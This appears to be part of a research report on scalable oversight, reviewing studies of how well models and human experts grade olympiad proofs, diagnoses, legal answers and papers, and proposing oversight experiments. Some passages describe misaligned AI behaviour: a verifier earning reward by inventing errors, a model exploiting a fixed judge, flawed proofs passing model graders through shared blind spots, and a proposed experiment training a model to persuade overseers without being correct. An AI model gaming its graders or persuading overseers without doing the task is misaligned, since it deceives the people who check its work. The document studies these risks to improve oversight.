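In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) measured how often models reach the right answer by an invalid argument. They used contest problems with short answers and had people read the reasoning whenever a model's answer was correct. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two models had found similar numbers of right answers. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, only 114 included an admission that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote 109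 of those.

### From a silver medal to full marks

In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together finished one point below the IMO gold-medal cutoff. They relied on formal verification, in which a program checks every step of a proof written in a special language. A year later an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level with proofs in ordinary language, each solving five of the six problems for full credit.

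Models on general release were still far behind. Luong and colleagues tested them on 30 new or recent problems of IMO difficulty. Gemini Deep Think earned 65.7% of the available points, while the best model from another company earned 23.3%.

By July 2026 a commercial model, Claude Opus 5, had achieved full marks on that year's IMO problems, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). A panel of three models accepted all 24 of its solutions. Human experts marked one solution to each of the six problems, so only models marked the other 18.

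### Who would ordinarily check these proofs

Most adults can't solve an IMO problem, so current models clearly outperform them as solvers, but the models may not be better at checking proofs. A reader can spot an unjustified step without knowing how to complete the proof. Elasky and colleagues also found that a model's lead in solving problems did not predict whether its criticisms helped a weaker judge.

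The typical overseer is probably a student or teacher who has asked a model for help, or a contractor paid by a developer to rate solutions. The graders in published studies are much more experienced. Dekoninck and colleagues used 13 judges who had competed at the IMO or reached the final stage of selection for it. Ma and colleagues used five people with experience of national olympiads or the Putnam, a difficult North American contest for undergraduates.

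These studies therefore compare models with some of the best available graders. An oversight experiment needs to compare models with mathematics undergraduates or ordinary contractors, whose grading these studies don't measure.

### Whether models grade as well as experts

The Open Proof Corpus contains 5,062 proofs by six models, covering 1,010 problems. Human judges marked each proof as correct or incorrect. Two judges independently marked about a tenth of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of those. Dekoninck and colleagues also tested models as graders on 292 proofs. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 89.3% of them when it judged each proof once, and on 90.8% when it took a majority vote of five attempts.

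The human figure measures agreement between two people, so it understates how accurate each of them is. Suppose each judge errs with probability p, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives p ≈ 5%, or an accuracy of about 95% for each judge. The human's mistakes also lower GPT-5's measured score. If its errors were independent of the human's, its true accuracy would be about 94% with one attempt and 95% with five. By these estimates, GPT-5 graded about as well as these experts, as Dekoninck and colleagues concluded.

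The independence assumption may be wrong. Most disagreements between the judges arose because someone had overlooked an error, and two judges can easily overlook the same subtle error. If they do, they agree on a wrong verdict, and a model that notices the error loses a mark. After the first several hundred proofs, the judges saw a list of possible problems written by the model o4-mini, but Dekoninck and colleagues found no significant change in how often the judges agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts. With 292 test proofs, the models' scores are also uncertain by about three points either way.

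Models were usually worse at judging their own proofs than those of other models. o3 correctly judged 77% of its own proofs, but 85% to 88% of those by the other three models in the comparison. A developer may therefore get a less reliable grade by asking a model to check its own work than by asking another model of similar ability.

### Accurate averages, unreliable individual grades

Google's ProofAutoGrader uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to mark proofs from 0 to 7, using a reference solution and marking guidelines. Luong and colleagues used it to mark 840 solutions by 14 models, then compared each model's average mark with its average mark from human experts. The correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

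Those correlations show that ProofAutoGrader can rank models. But a grader can get an average score right while misgrading many individual proofs, because marks that are too high offset marks that are too low. Errors don't cancel out this way when an overseer is deciding whether to accept a particular proof.

Luong and colleagues tested how well models grade individual proofs using IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs with human marks. Models had to put each proof into one of four roughly equal categories, without a reference solution or guidelines. The best model, o3, chose the same category as the human only 54.0% of the time. Some of the mistakes were small, such as calling a complete proof "almost correct". ProofAutoGrader sometimes missed a basic logical error or marked down a correct proof for its unusual approach.

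Ma and colleagues measured how much the missing guidance mattered by varying the information they gave several models and comparing the models' grades with expert grades on 435 proofs.

| What the grader received | o3's average error, in points | GPT-5's average error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| The proof alone | 1.68 | 1.71 |
| The proof and a reference solution | 1.33 | 1.40 |
| The proof and a marking scheme | 1.07 | 1.02 |
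| The proof, a reference solution and a marking scheme | 0.96 | 1.06 |

The marking scheme helped more than the reference solution. Some of that help was mathematical, since a scheme lists the main steps of a proof. But a scheme also specifies how many points to deduct for a gap, which a grader can't work out from mathematical skill alone. Dekoninck and colleagues asked only whether a proof was correct, and found that giving GPT-5 a reference solution made almost no difference. Exact marks are therefore a poor measure of whether a model can find errors.

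### Flawed proofs that models accept

*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested model graders on mathematics from late undergraduate and early graduate courses. Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours marking over 1,300 proofs by five models. Two experts marked each problem's solutions where possible, and a third resolved their disagreements. Seven models then graded the same proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, with a pass defined as a score of at least 0.9 out of 1.

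The table shows three of the model graders. The last column and the shares of valid proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick rejected are calculated from the published pass rates.

| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Valid proofs failed | Agreement with the experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 74% |

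GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader, had a catch rate of only 62%. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was closest to the experts', partly because it failed many valid proofs, which offset some of the flawed ones it passed. A developer who compared only pass rates would therefore have chosen DeepSeek-V3 over GPT-5.2 Pro.

The models' bias also varied by subject. Several were too generous in combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, and too strict in complex analysis, where experts accept routine steps left unwritten. Telling GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise unexplained use of advanced theorems barely changed how closely its grades matched the experts'. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that training graders may work better than giving them longer instructions.

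These results look much worse than GPT-5's on the Open Proof Corpus, but the two studies used different problems, standards and mixtures of proofs. When most proofs are correct, a model can also agree with experts often while missing many of the flawed ones. GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts 82% of the time largely because two thirds of the proofs were correct.

### Inserting the errors deliberately

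Researchers can be more certain that a proof is wrong if they insert the errors themselves, as OpenAI's contractors did with programs when training CriticGPT. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues started from correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. For each test proof, they chose a target mark at random, then inserted subtle errors meant to lower the proof to that mark. Some errors were imprecise notation, and others were lemmas applied without justification. Two annotators graded the resulting 48 proofs.

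Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It weights disagreements by their square, so a four-point gap counts sixteen times as much as a one-point gap. The two experts scored 0.76 against each other. None of the tested models reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without these aids, the best score was 0.53.

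That is evidence that expert-level grading is not yet a solved problem, though all 48 proofs come from six problems. The main comparisons used models such as Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which were not the strongest available by October 2026. A correct solution with an inserted mistake may also differ from a model's failed attempt, where the whole approach can be wrong.

The experimenters knew where they had inserted an error in each proof, but graders still had to decide how many points to deduct for it, which left some doubt about the correct mark. The two experts gave exactly the same grade to only 58% of the proofs, although they were within one point on 85%.

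### When model graders and the human disagree

In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (August 2026), Grayzel looked more closely at such disagreements. Grayzel tested three cheap open-weight models, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B, on the 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench. Each model received the problem, a reference solution and the proof, but no marking scheme. It could award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and a score of 6 or more counted as a pass.

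On a sample of 200 proofs, the cheap models did about as well as far more expensive ones. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human's pass-or-fail decision 87.5% of the time and cost 32 cents for the whole sample. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time and cost $32.45. The 87.5% was the best of four runs, which averaged 85.1%, so the two models are effectively tied. A grader that failed every proof would have agreed 71.5% of the time, because the human failed most of them.

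Grayzel then passed a proof only if all three cheap models passed it. The results differed from the human grader's on 121 proofs in the full set.

| | Human passed the proof | Human failed the proof |
|---|---|---|
| All three models passed it | 265 | 45 |
| At least one model failed it | 76 | 614 |

Assuming the human was always right, the models caught 93% of the flawed proofs (614 of 659) and wrongly rejected 22% of the good ones (76 of 341). This catch rate is much higher than GPT-5.2 Pro's on university mathematics, but the models here had reference solutions, and a proof passed only if all three approved it.

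To examine the disputes, Grayzel gave 40 of the 121 proofs to GPT-5.5, a stronger model, without showing it the earlier grades. GPT-5.5 agreed with the cheap models in 18 cases and with the human in 22.

| Type of dispute | Number in the full set | Number sampled | GPT-5.5 sided with the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models passed, human failed | 45 | 25 | 10 |
| Models failed, human passed | 76 | 15 | 8 |

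The sample contains a larger share of the first type than the full set does. After adjustment for that difference, GPT-5.5 would have backed the models in about 58 of the 121 disputes. If GPT-5.5 was always right, the human grade was wrong on about 6% of the 1,000 proofs, close to the 5% error rate estimated for the Open Proof Corpus judges. The similar rates make it plausible that many of the disputes were human mistakes, but don't show which ones.

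Although GPT-5.5 is stronger overall than the models it is judging, it is a poor tie-breaker because it may make the same mistakes they do. It may also miss an error that the human found, or object to a step that an experienced grader would rightly accept.

Many disputes were also about convention. Grayzel reports that GPT-5.5 typically accepted the broad argument and then based its verdict on one technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. Two graders could disagree on such a point even if they agreed on all the mathematics in the proof. Only the contest's marking rules can settle it, and none of the models had them.

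The scoring scale caused further disagreements. Of the 45 proofs that the models passed and the human failed, the human had given 32 a score of 4 or 5. The models could not give either score, so they had to choose between 1 and 6, and 6 counts as a pass. When GPT-5.5 agreed with the human that a proof the models had passed should fail, it gave the proof 0 or 1, about three points away from the human's score on average.

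No one re-examined the 879 proofs on which the models and the human agreed. Some of those shared verdicts could also be wrong, particularly where a proof contains an error that is hard for both models and humans to spot.

Formal verification wouldn't resolve most of these cases. Lean, a programming language for writing and checking proofs, can establish that a statement is true, but graders already know the olympiad statements are true. They have to decide whether a particular written argument proves the statement. Anyone translating that argument into Lean would have to fill in its missing steps, and might repair the gap in dispute.

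Fresh human graders could settle more of the disputed grades by recording both a mark and the first step that doesn't follow. Another grader can then check that objection, which is easier than searching the whole proof. If the objection is about how much detail the contest requires, experimenters should leave the proof out of a test of error-finding.

### Training a prover against a verifier

Grayzel's judges were open-weight models, and open-weight models can also write proofs at this level. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, where the best human score was 90. Mathematical experts graded the final proofs.

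The researchers first trained a verifier, a model that reads a proof, lists its problems and gives it a score. Experts had scored a sample of proofs 1 if complete, 0.5 if sound with minor errors, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. The verifier received more reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

A verifier could earn this reward in full by correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it invented the errors it reported. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second checker, the meta-verifier, to decide whether the reported errors existed and justified the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an accurate score backed by invented errors no longer earned full reward.

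They then trained a prover to write proofs that the verifier would score highly. The prover also had to assess its own work. For a response in the required format, its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The verifier supplied the proof score. The self-assessment score was high if the prover predicted the proof score accurately and the meta-verifier approved of its explanation. If the verifier gives a proof 0, a prover that claims the proof is perfect gets nothing, while one that explains its failure accurately can get 0.24. If the verifier gives a proof 1, a prover that recognises this can get the full reward of 1, while one that wrongly gives itself 0 gets 0.76. This rewards the prover for admitting errors it can't fix, but rewards it more for fixing them.

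As the prover improved, its mistakes became harder for the verifier to find, so Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check any errors it reported. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, that score became the proof's label. If no analysis found a valid problem, the proof got a label of 1. They then trained the verifier on these labels. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and they report that in spot checks the labels agreed well with expert judgement.

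Retraining the verifier addresses a weakness in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, where a model learned to exploit a fixed judge. But the prover still learns to satisfy the verifier, and "honest" self-assessment here means predicting the verifier's assessment. If the verifier and meta-verifier consistently miss one kind of error, repeated checking will label proofs containing that error as correct and train both models to accept them.

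### A shared blind spot at the 2026 olympiad

In September 2026, *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) described an NVIDIA system that depended on the same kind of repeated checking. The system was an official entry in the 2026 IMO, where it scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal cutoff. It used three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model with 550 billion parameters, and had no access to the internet, a formal prover or other tools.

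For each problem, the system first wrote 384 proofs. Two of the models each checked every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 checks gave it full marks. Otherwise, it used the checkers' criticisms to revise the most promising attempts, for up to eight rounds. All three models then helped choose which finished proof to submit.

The official graders gave full marks to four of the six solutions and one point each to the other two, Problems 3 and 6. NVIDIA's internal checkers had estimated a total of about 32, and a separate panel of models that graded the proofs after the contest arrived at about the same figure. Both gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6, and Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a blind spot that the model graders share.

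An error of two points out of 42 is small, but it fell entirely on the two problems the system had failed to solve. More votes from similar models might not have exposed it. This is a reason to give more weight to the six Claude Opus 5 solutions that people marked than to the 18 that only models accepted, though it isn't evidence that any of those 18 were wrong.

NVIDIA released the trained models, their training data, the code, the submitted proofs and 200 new olympiad-level problems. Outsiders can therefore study the system's mistakes and train it further, which they can't do with Opus 5. Running it at full strength takes a lot of computing. The contest run took about 4,800 hours of processor time on NVIDIA's GB200 chips, although the system had found all six submitted proofs within the first 1,464 hours. An experiment that needs flawed proofs could use far fewer attempts.

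Smaller models may be enough to check proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues trained an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters on their human verdicts, and its grading accuracy rose from 71% to 88% using five votes per proof. The test proofs came from the same collection as the training proofs, so the model would probably be less accurate on proofs from other sources.

### What expert grading costs

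Expert grading, the reference standard, may cost more than the model. In Gonzalez and colleagues' study, experts spent a combined 45 minutes or so grading each proof on university-level problems. Grading proofs in research mathematics takes longer and requires rarer expertise.

First Proof tests AI systems on questions from mathematicians' own research. Its first round had no funding or formal grading. The organisers found some answers "nearly impossible to vet", according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. For the second round, in June 2026, they paid experts to spend two days at Harvard grading four systems' answers to ten problems. Lauren Williams, a mathematician on the team, called grading AI solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" in Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*.

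In Harvard CMSA's *First Proof, Second Batch*, graders rated answers without knowing which system had written them. They used a four-step scale from essentially flawless to rejected, much as journal referees would. Even so, some answers fell on the border between minor and major revisions, and the best system's score remained "six or seven" out of ten. Olympiad problems are a more practical starting point because their solutions are shorter, the correct results are known and many former contestants can grade them.

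### An experiment with undergraduate overseers

Researchers could test oversight of olympiad proofs now, with an open-weight model as the author and mathematics undergraduates without olympiad training as the overseers. Before the experiment, each student would try to solve a few of the problems and grade a few proofs unaided, so that the researchers could measure the gaps in both solving and grading.

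The model would write several proofs for each of NVIDIA's 200 new problems, and former olympiad contestants would grade them until the researchers had 100 valid proofs and 100 with a definite error. Two graders would independently apply a marking scheme and identify the first faulty step, and a third would resolve disagreements. The researchers would drop proofs whose validity depended only on how much detail a contest requires. Grading 400 candidate proofs would take about 300 hours at the rate in Gonzalez and colleagues' study, and probably longer with this extra work.

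Students would then accept or reject proofs under one of three conditions:

- with the proof alone
- with a criticism of the proof written by the same model
- with a debate in which one copy of the model attacks the proof and another defends it

Each student would see a given proof only once, in a supervised room without web access or other AI systems, and would have 30 minutes to judge it. Two students would judge each proof under each condition, for a total of 1,200 judgements and 600 hours of student time. Each condition would include 200 judgements of flawed proofs, which would give a good chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 50% to 65%. Repeated judgements of the same proof and by the same student would make the comparison somewhat less precise.

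The researchers would report the catch rate and false alarms separately. With equal numbers of valid and flawed proofs, the deference baseline would be 50%, which is easy to beat. The researchers should also compare the students with an open-weight model grading the proofs alone, since the students might do better to adopt its verdicts if they had reason to trust it.

Researchers could train a reward model on the students' decisions, then use it to train the proof-writing model to win the students' approval. New students and olympiad graders would judge the resulting proofs. If the students accepted more proofs than before but the graders didn't find more of them valid, the model would have learned to persuade students without proving more. Researchers could use a smaller open-weight model for this training, as long as it still solved problems that the students could not.

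## Legal and medical work checked by professionals

A practising dermatologist or lawyer has much of the knowledge that the laypeople in Recchia and colleagues' study lacked. Clinics and law firms that use models depend on these professionals to oversee them, because the professionals remain responsible for the advice. Models now beat many professionals at answering questions in their own field, but fewer studies have measured whether those professionals can still correct a model's answers.

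### Physicians revising a model's answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health. For scoring replies, 262 physicians wrote criteria, such as a symptom the reply should ask about or a dangerous suggestion it should avoid. A GPT model checks each reply against these criteria. OpenAI also had physicians write replies. Some worked unaided, while others could start from replies by OpenAI's models of September 2024 or April 2025. Physicians improved on the September 2024 replies but did not raise the scores of the April 2025 ones.

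The physicians may still have noticed mistakes. They may have corrected errors in some replies and cut useful material from others, which would leave the average unchanged. A physician who trims a long reply to what a worried patient needs can also lose points, because the criteria may reward the details they removed. OpenAI built the test, trained the models and supplied the grader, although outside physicians wrote the criteria.

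### Diagnosis with and without a model

Three studies have tested physicians with a model, physicians without it, and the model alone. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the earliest, a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians complex written cases and let half the physicians use GPT-4. *From Tool to Teammate* randomly assigned 70 clinicians to either their usual resources or a custom GPT system. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* tested 46 physicians with CORA, a system that looks up and cites medical texts. CORA used the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout. The table's score for CORA alone comes from the study's published counts.

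| Study | Physicians without the model | Physicians with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* (average accuracy) | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| CORA (share of answers right) | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The three studies scored answers differently, so only comparisons within a row mean much. In every row, the model alone did best.

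The physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial gained almost nothing from GPT-4, and the trial did not establish why. They may have asked it the wrong things, or seen the right diagnosis and dismissed it. *From Tool to Teammate* removed part of that uncertainty by showing every clinician the system's assessment. The clinician and the system each assessed the case, and the system then wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians came much closer to the model's score, and the remaining difference was not significant. Whether the system gave its assessment before or after the clinician made no significant difference. Tufano and colleagues recommended using the order of presentation to keep overseers independent in code review, and this result is mild evidence against relying on order for this purpose.

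The form of the advice can matter too. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment in which a model's standard output raised physicians' accuracy by 5.0 percentage points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

### The errors dermatologists caught

The CORA study is the closest of the three to an oversight experiment, because it recorded each physician's own answer before they saw the model's. The participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after residency. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, mostly from medical exams. After answering a question alone, the physician saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed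 their own. The instructions forbade textbooks, colleagues and other AI tools.

The published counts cover 736 decisions, and the model was wrong in 92 of them.

| Before seeing the model's answer | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 473 decisions; 467 still right afterwards | 48 decisions; 31 still right afterwards |
| Physician wrong | 171 decisions; 110 right afterwards | 44 decisions; none right afterwards |

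Physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the model was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. Accepting every model answer would therefore have produced 36 more correct decisions. To match the model's accuracy despite those 67 wrong answers, physicians would have had to end with the right answer in about 73% of the cases where the model was wrong, rather than 34%.

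In all 31 of those successes, the physician had already answered the question correctly. No physician who started out wrong worked out the right answer from a faulty one and its citations. The physicians in this study mostly checked by remembering the answer and sticking to it, much as Recchia and colleagues suspected laypeople did in the 2022 exam experiment.

Physicians relied heavily on whether the citations seemed to support the answer:

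| Situation | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Model right, physician wrong: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Model wrong, physician right: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A passage can be about the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the researchers think physicians often missed this. But the physicians rated the citations after seeing the answer, so those who already doubted it may have judged its citations more harshly. The researchers did not vary the citations experimentally, and the lower row is based on 48 decisions. They also had no group that reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the overall gain may come from taking a second look.

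### Lawyers and legal research

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) is the most detailed blind comparison with practising lawyers. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss supplied 200 research questions with reference answers, and the organisers later discarded one question. Lawyers at a US firm had two weeks to answer and could use any research tool except generative AI. ChatGPT and three specialist products answered the same questions in July 2025. At least two lawyers or law librarians scored each answer without knowing its origin. Accuracy counted for half the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

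The lawyers scored 69%, and the products scored between 74% and 78%. ChatGPT was as accurate as the specialist products, at 80%, but cited weaker sources. The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question.

Vals AI also reports that the products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions where they did better. Those margins would imply an overall lead of about 21 points, roughly three times the lead in the overall scores. They must therefore come from some other calculation, and the overall scores are safer to rely on.

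Two of the published examples show how the lawyers' and the products' answers differed. One question asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers gave the statutory definition and one ruling and scored 18%, while the products explained the exceptions and scored 80% to 100%. Another asked about a buyer's rights under California law when a "sponsor" sells through an unlicensed "broker". The lawyers recognised the vocabulary of securities sales and scored 100%. The products scored between 3% and 80%, and some lost marks because they mistook it for a question about real estate. A supervising lawyer would probably have caught that mistake quickly, but might not have noticed a missing exception.

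Vals AI discloses a customer relationship with one or more of the vendors in the comparison, and it let vendors withdraw before publication. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). The published range may therefore overstate how well legal AI products perform as a group, although withdrawals wouldn't change ChatGPT's score. Guha, Zhang and colleagues complain in *There is no free benchmark* that little information exists on how well widely marketed legal tools perform.

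In contract editing, however, lawyers outscored every AI tool that Vals AI tested earlier in 2025, Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported. Those tools are nearly two years old, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

### Judges who depart from the law

It is harder to say what a better answer would be when the professionals are judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave federal judges a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether the lower court had followed a weak precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which is legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more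 than the defendant.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the same case and compared its responses with those of the 31 judges. The model responded strongly to the precedent and not at all to sympathy, and prompting it to behave more like a human judge had little success. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like the model.

A second comparison used a car accident case from Klerman and Spamann's *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), in which the outcome depended on which state's law applied. Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes each to decide the case and found at best weak evidence that the law influenced their decisions. When Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-5, it followed the governing law every time, while the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes. After describing these results in a lecture,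 Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" (University of Chicago Law School, *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*).

Some of the judges' departures were plain errors, and a model that avoids them is better in that respect. But where the law sets a flexible standard instead of a fixed rule, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using discretion that the standard allows. Whether sympathy for a defendant is a bias or part of good judging depends on what judges are for, which more data on what judges and models decide will not settle. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that models are not yet fit for any use in judges' chambers.

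The war crimes experiment also suggests that experts' explanations can be an unreliable reference standard. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's character, which was what had affected the outcome. A researcher who trained or scored a model against those opinions would be relying on an account of the judges' decisions that the experiment contradicts. Posner similarly points out that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision.

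On some legal questions, language models give nearly opposite answers. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment on a question from law and economics: whether someone should break a contract when a better deal comes along and they can fully compensate the other party. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The answers reflect different theories of what a promise is, so neither contains a mistake that an overseer could catch, and a user who consults only one model has no way of knowing that they differ.

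### Rubrics written by the profession

HealthBench and the Vals AI study both score answers against criteria or reference answers written by members of the profession that the models outperform. These scores can still show that a model is better than a professional. A lawyer who writes a reference answer with sources to hand can set a higher standard than a colleague answering a long list of questions, and a model can come closer to that standard than the colleague does.

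The method stops working when the model is better than the people who wrote the criteria. The model gets no credit for valid points they missed and loses marks for contradicting mistakes they share. Models trained on the profession's writing may also repeat its mistakes and score well for doing so. Vals AI let its evaluators use discretion when a reference answer was incomplete, but this helps only if the evaluator recognises the better answer.

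Scoring criteria can also favour longer answers. Vals AI concedes that the lawyers' shorter answers may have lost marks for omitting elements of the reference answer, even when their conclusions were right. A client who wanted a quick yes or no might have preferred the lawyer's answer.

Experts can also choose between two answers without using a fixed list. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen contract-law professors wrote answers to 40 questions of the kind students ask in office hours. They then made 2,918 blind comparisons, each time choosing the answer they would rather give a student. They preferred answers from the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, which could consult the textbook, to their colleagues' answers 75.33% of the time. The professors flagged 3.53% of the models' answers as harmful to a student's learning, compared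 with 12.06% of their colleagues', although the rate for individual professors ranged from 1% to almost 40%.

The professors agreed with each other more than a shared liking for the models would explain, so they were applying some common standard. Longer answers tended to win, but length and other measurable features of style accounted for only part of the models' lead. The study can't distinguish an answer that is better from one that only seems better to a contracts professor. Nobody independently checked the law in the answers or verified the harm flags. If a model made a subtle error that most contracts professors would miss, the method would count the answer as a win.

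*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that practising attorneys ranked model answers much more accurately by comparing them in pairs than by scoring them against a rubric. The researchers had generated answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. The attorneys' pairwise choices had a rank correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for their rubric scores. One co-author works at Harvey, which sells legal AI.

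This result is weaker evidence against rubrics than it looks, because the test suited comparison. The October 2026 survey *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* points out that prompting had made the weaker answers worse in every respect, so an overall impression was enough to rank them. Real answers differ in which issues they address, and a rubric records those differences. *JudgmentBench* also did not validate its rubrics on graded answers. Comparison has a further limitation for oversight, because the better of two answers can still be wrong.

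### Doing the work and checking it

Most of these studies show that models do some professional work better, but not that they check it better. The evidence on checking is thin and mixed. *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2025) found that model grades for law exams correlated with a human grader's at up to 0.93 when the model had a detailed rubric. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o graded model-written papers for the written exam for Poland's National Board of Appeal. It gave every paper a higher mark than the examining committee did and largely overlooked the legal and logical weaknesses the committee had listed, even though it had been given the correct legal analysis. The two results are compatible because a lenient grader can still rank papers correctly. Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced.

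Professionals could therefore be worse than a model at answering questions but still better at spotting certain faults, as the lawyers might have been with the "sponsor" question. Only the CORA study measured anything close to this, and its physicians did worse than the model alone.

Dermatology already meets several requirements for an oversight test. The performance gap between model and physician occurs naturally, an open-weight model is enough to produce it, and practising physicians are the typical overseers. However, the model makes few errors for physicians to catch. To detect whether a method raises the share of wrong answers that physicians reject from 35% to 50%, researchers need about 170 judgements of wrong answers per experimental condition. With a model that is right 87.5% of the time, that takes about 1,360 judgements per condition.

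The CORA researchers also built a harder set of questions from dermatology case reports published in 2025 or later. The correct answer is the published diagnosis, which comes from the patient's own doctors rather than a rubric. With retrieval, Llama-4 Scout correctly answered 62.2% of the questions for which it found enough relevant material. At that accuracy, about 450 judgements per condition would be enough. The original participants needed 20 to 30 minutes for 16 questions, so 450 judgements would take physicians around twelve hours in total, or somewhat longer because these questions have no answer options.

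Nobody has yet reported how accurate dermatologists are on these cases without help, and a model that is right 62% of the time may not outperform them. Researchers would have to measure the dermatologists' unaided accuracy first, and use a stronger open-weight model if this one does not outperform them. A language model also wrote the questions from the reports and screened them, so specialists should check a sample.

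Physicians would then accept or reject the model's diagnosis after seeing it alone, with its citations, or with an argument for the most likely alternative, written by a second copy of the model. A control group, which the original study lacked, would reconsider its own diagnoses without a model. The CORA researchers propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or only share their subject, which would show whether citations cause the misplaced trust. Researchers could also give the model an incentive to mislead by rewarding it in training when physicians accept its diagnosis, as in the olympiad experiment.

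A legal version could start from answers like those Vals AI collected, which its evaluators scored against the law firms' reference answers. A second group of lawyers could judge the same answers without the reference answers, as a supervising lawyer has to, using a legal database and a fixed amount of time. The first group's scores would be the reference standard, and the difference between the groups would show how many bad answers lawyers miss when they don't already know the relevant law. Questions on which specialists disagree would have to be excluded, unless the lawyers were judging only whether each cited case exists, is still good law and supports the claim it is cited for.

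## Refereeing research papers and judging research proposals

Before accepting a paper, most journals and conferences ask researchers in the same field to read it. These referees, who are usually unpaid, oversee the paper by advising the editor on whether to publish it and telling the authors what to fix. When a model writes the report instead, the author or editor who reads it oversees the model. None of these overseers has an answer key, because nobody has a complete list of a manuscript's flaws or knows in advance which research proposals will succeed.

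Models already write many of these reports. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) cites a detector's estimate that AI wrote about 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and had some part in more than half.

### Claude against paid experts

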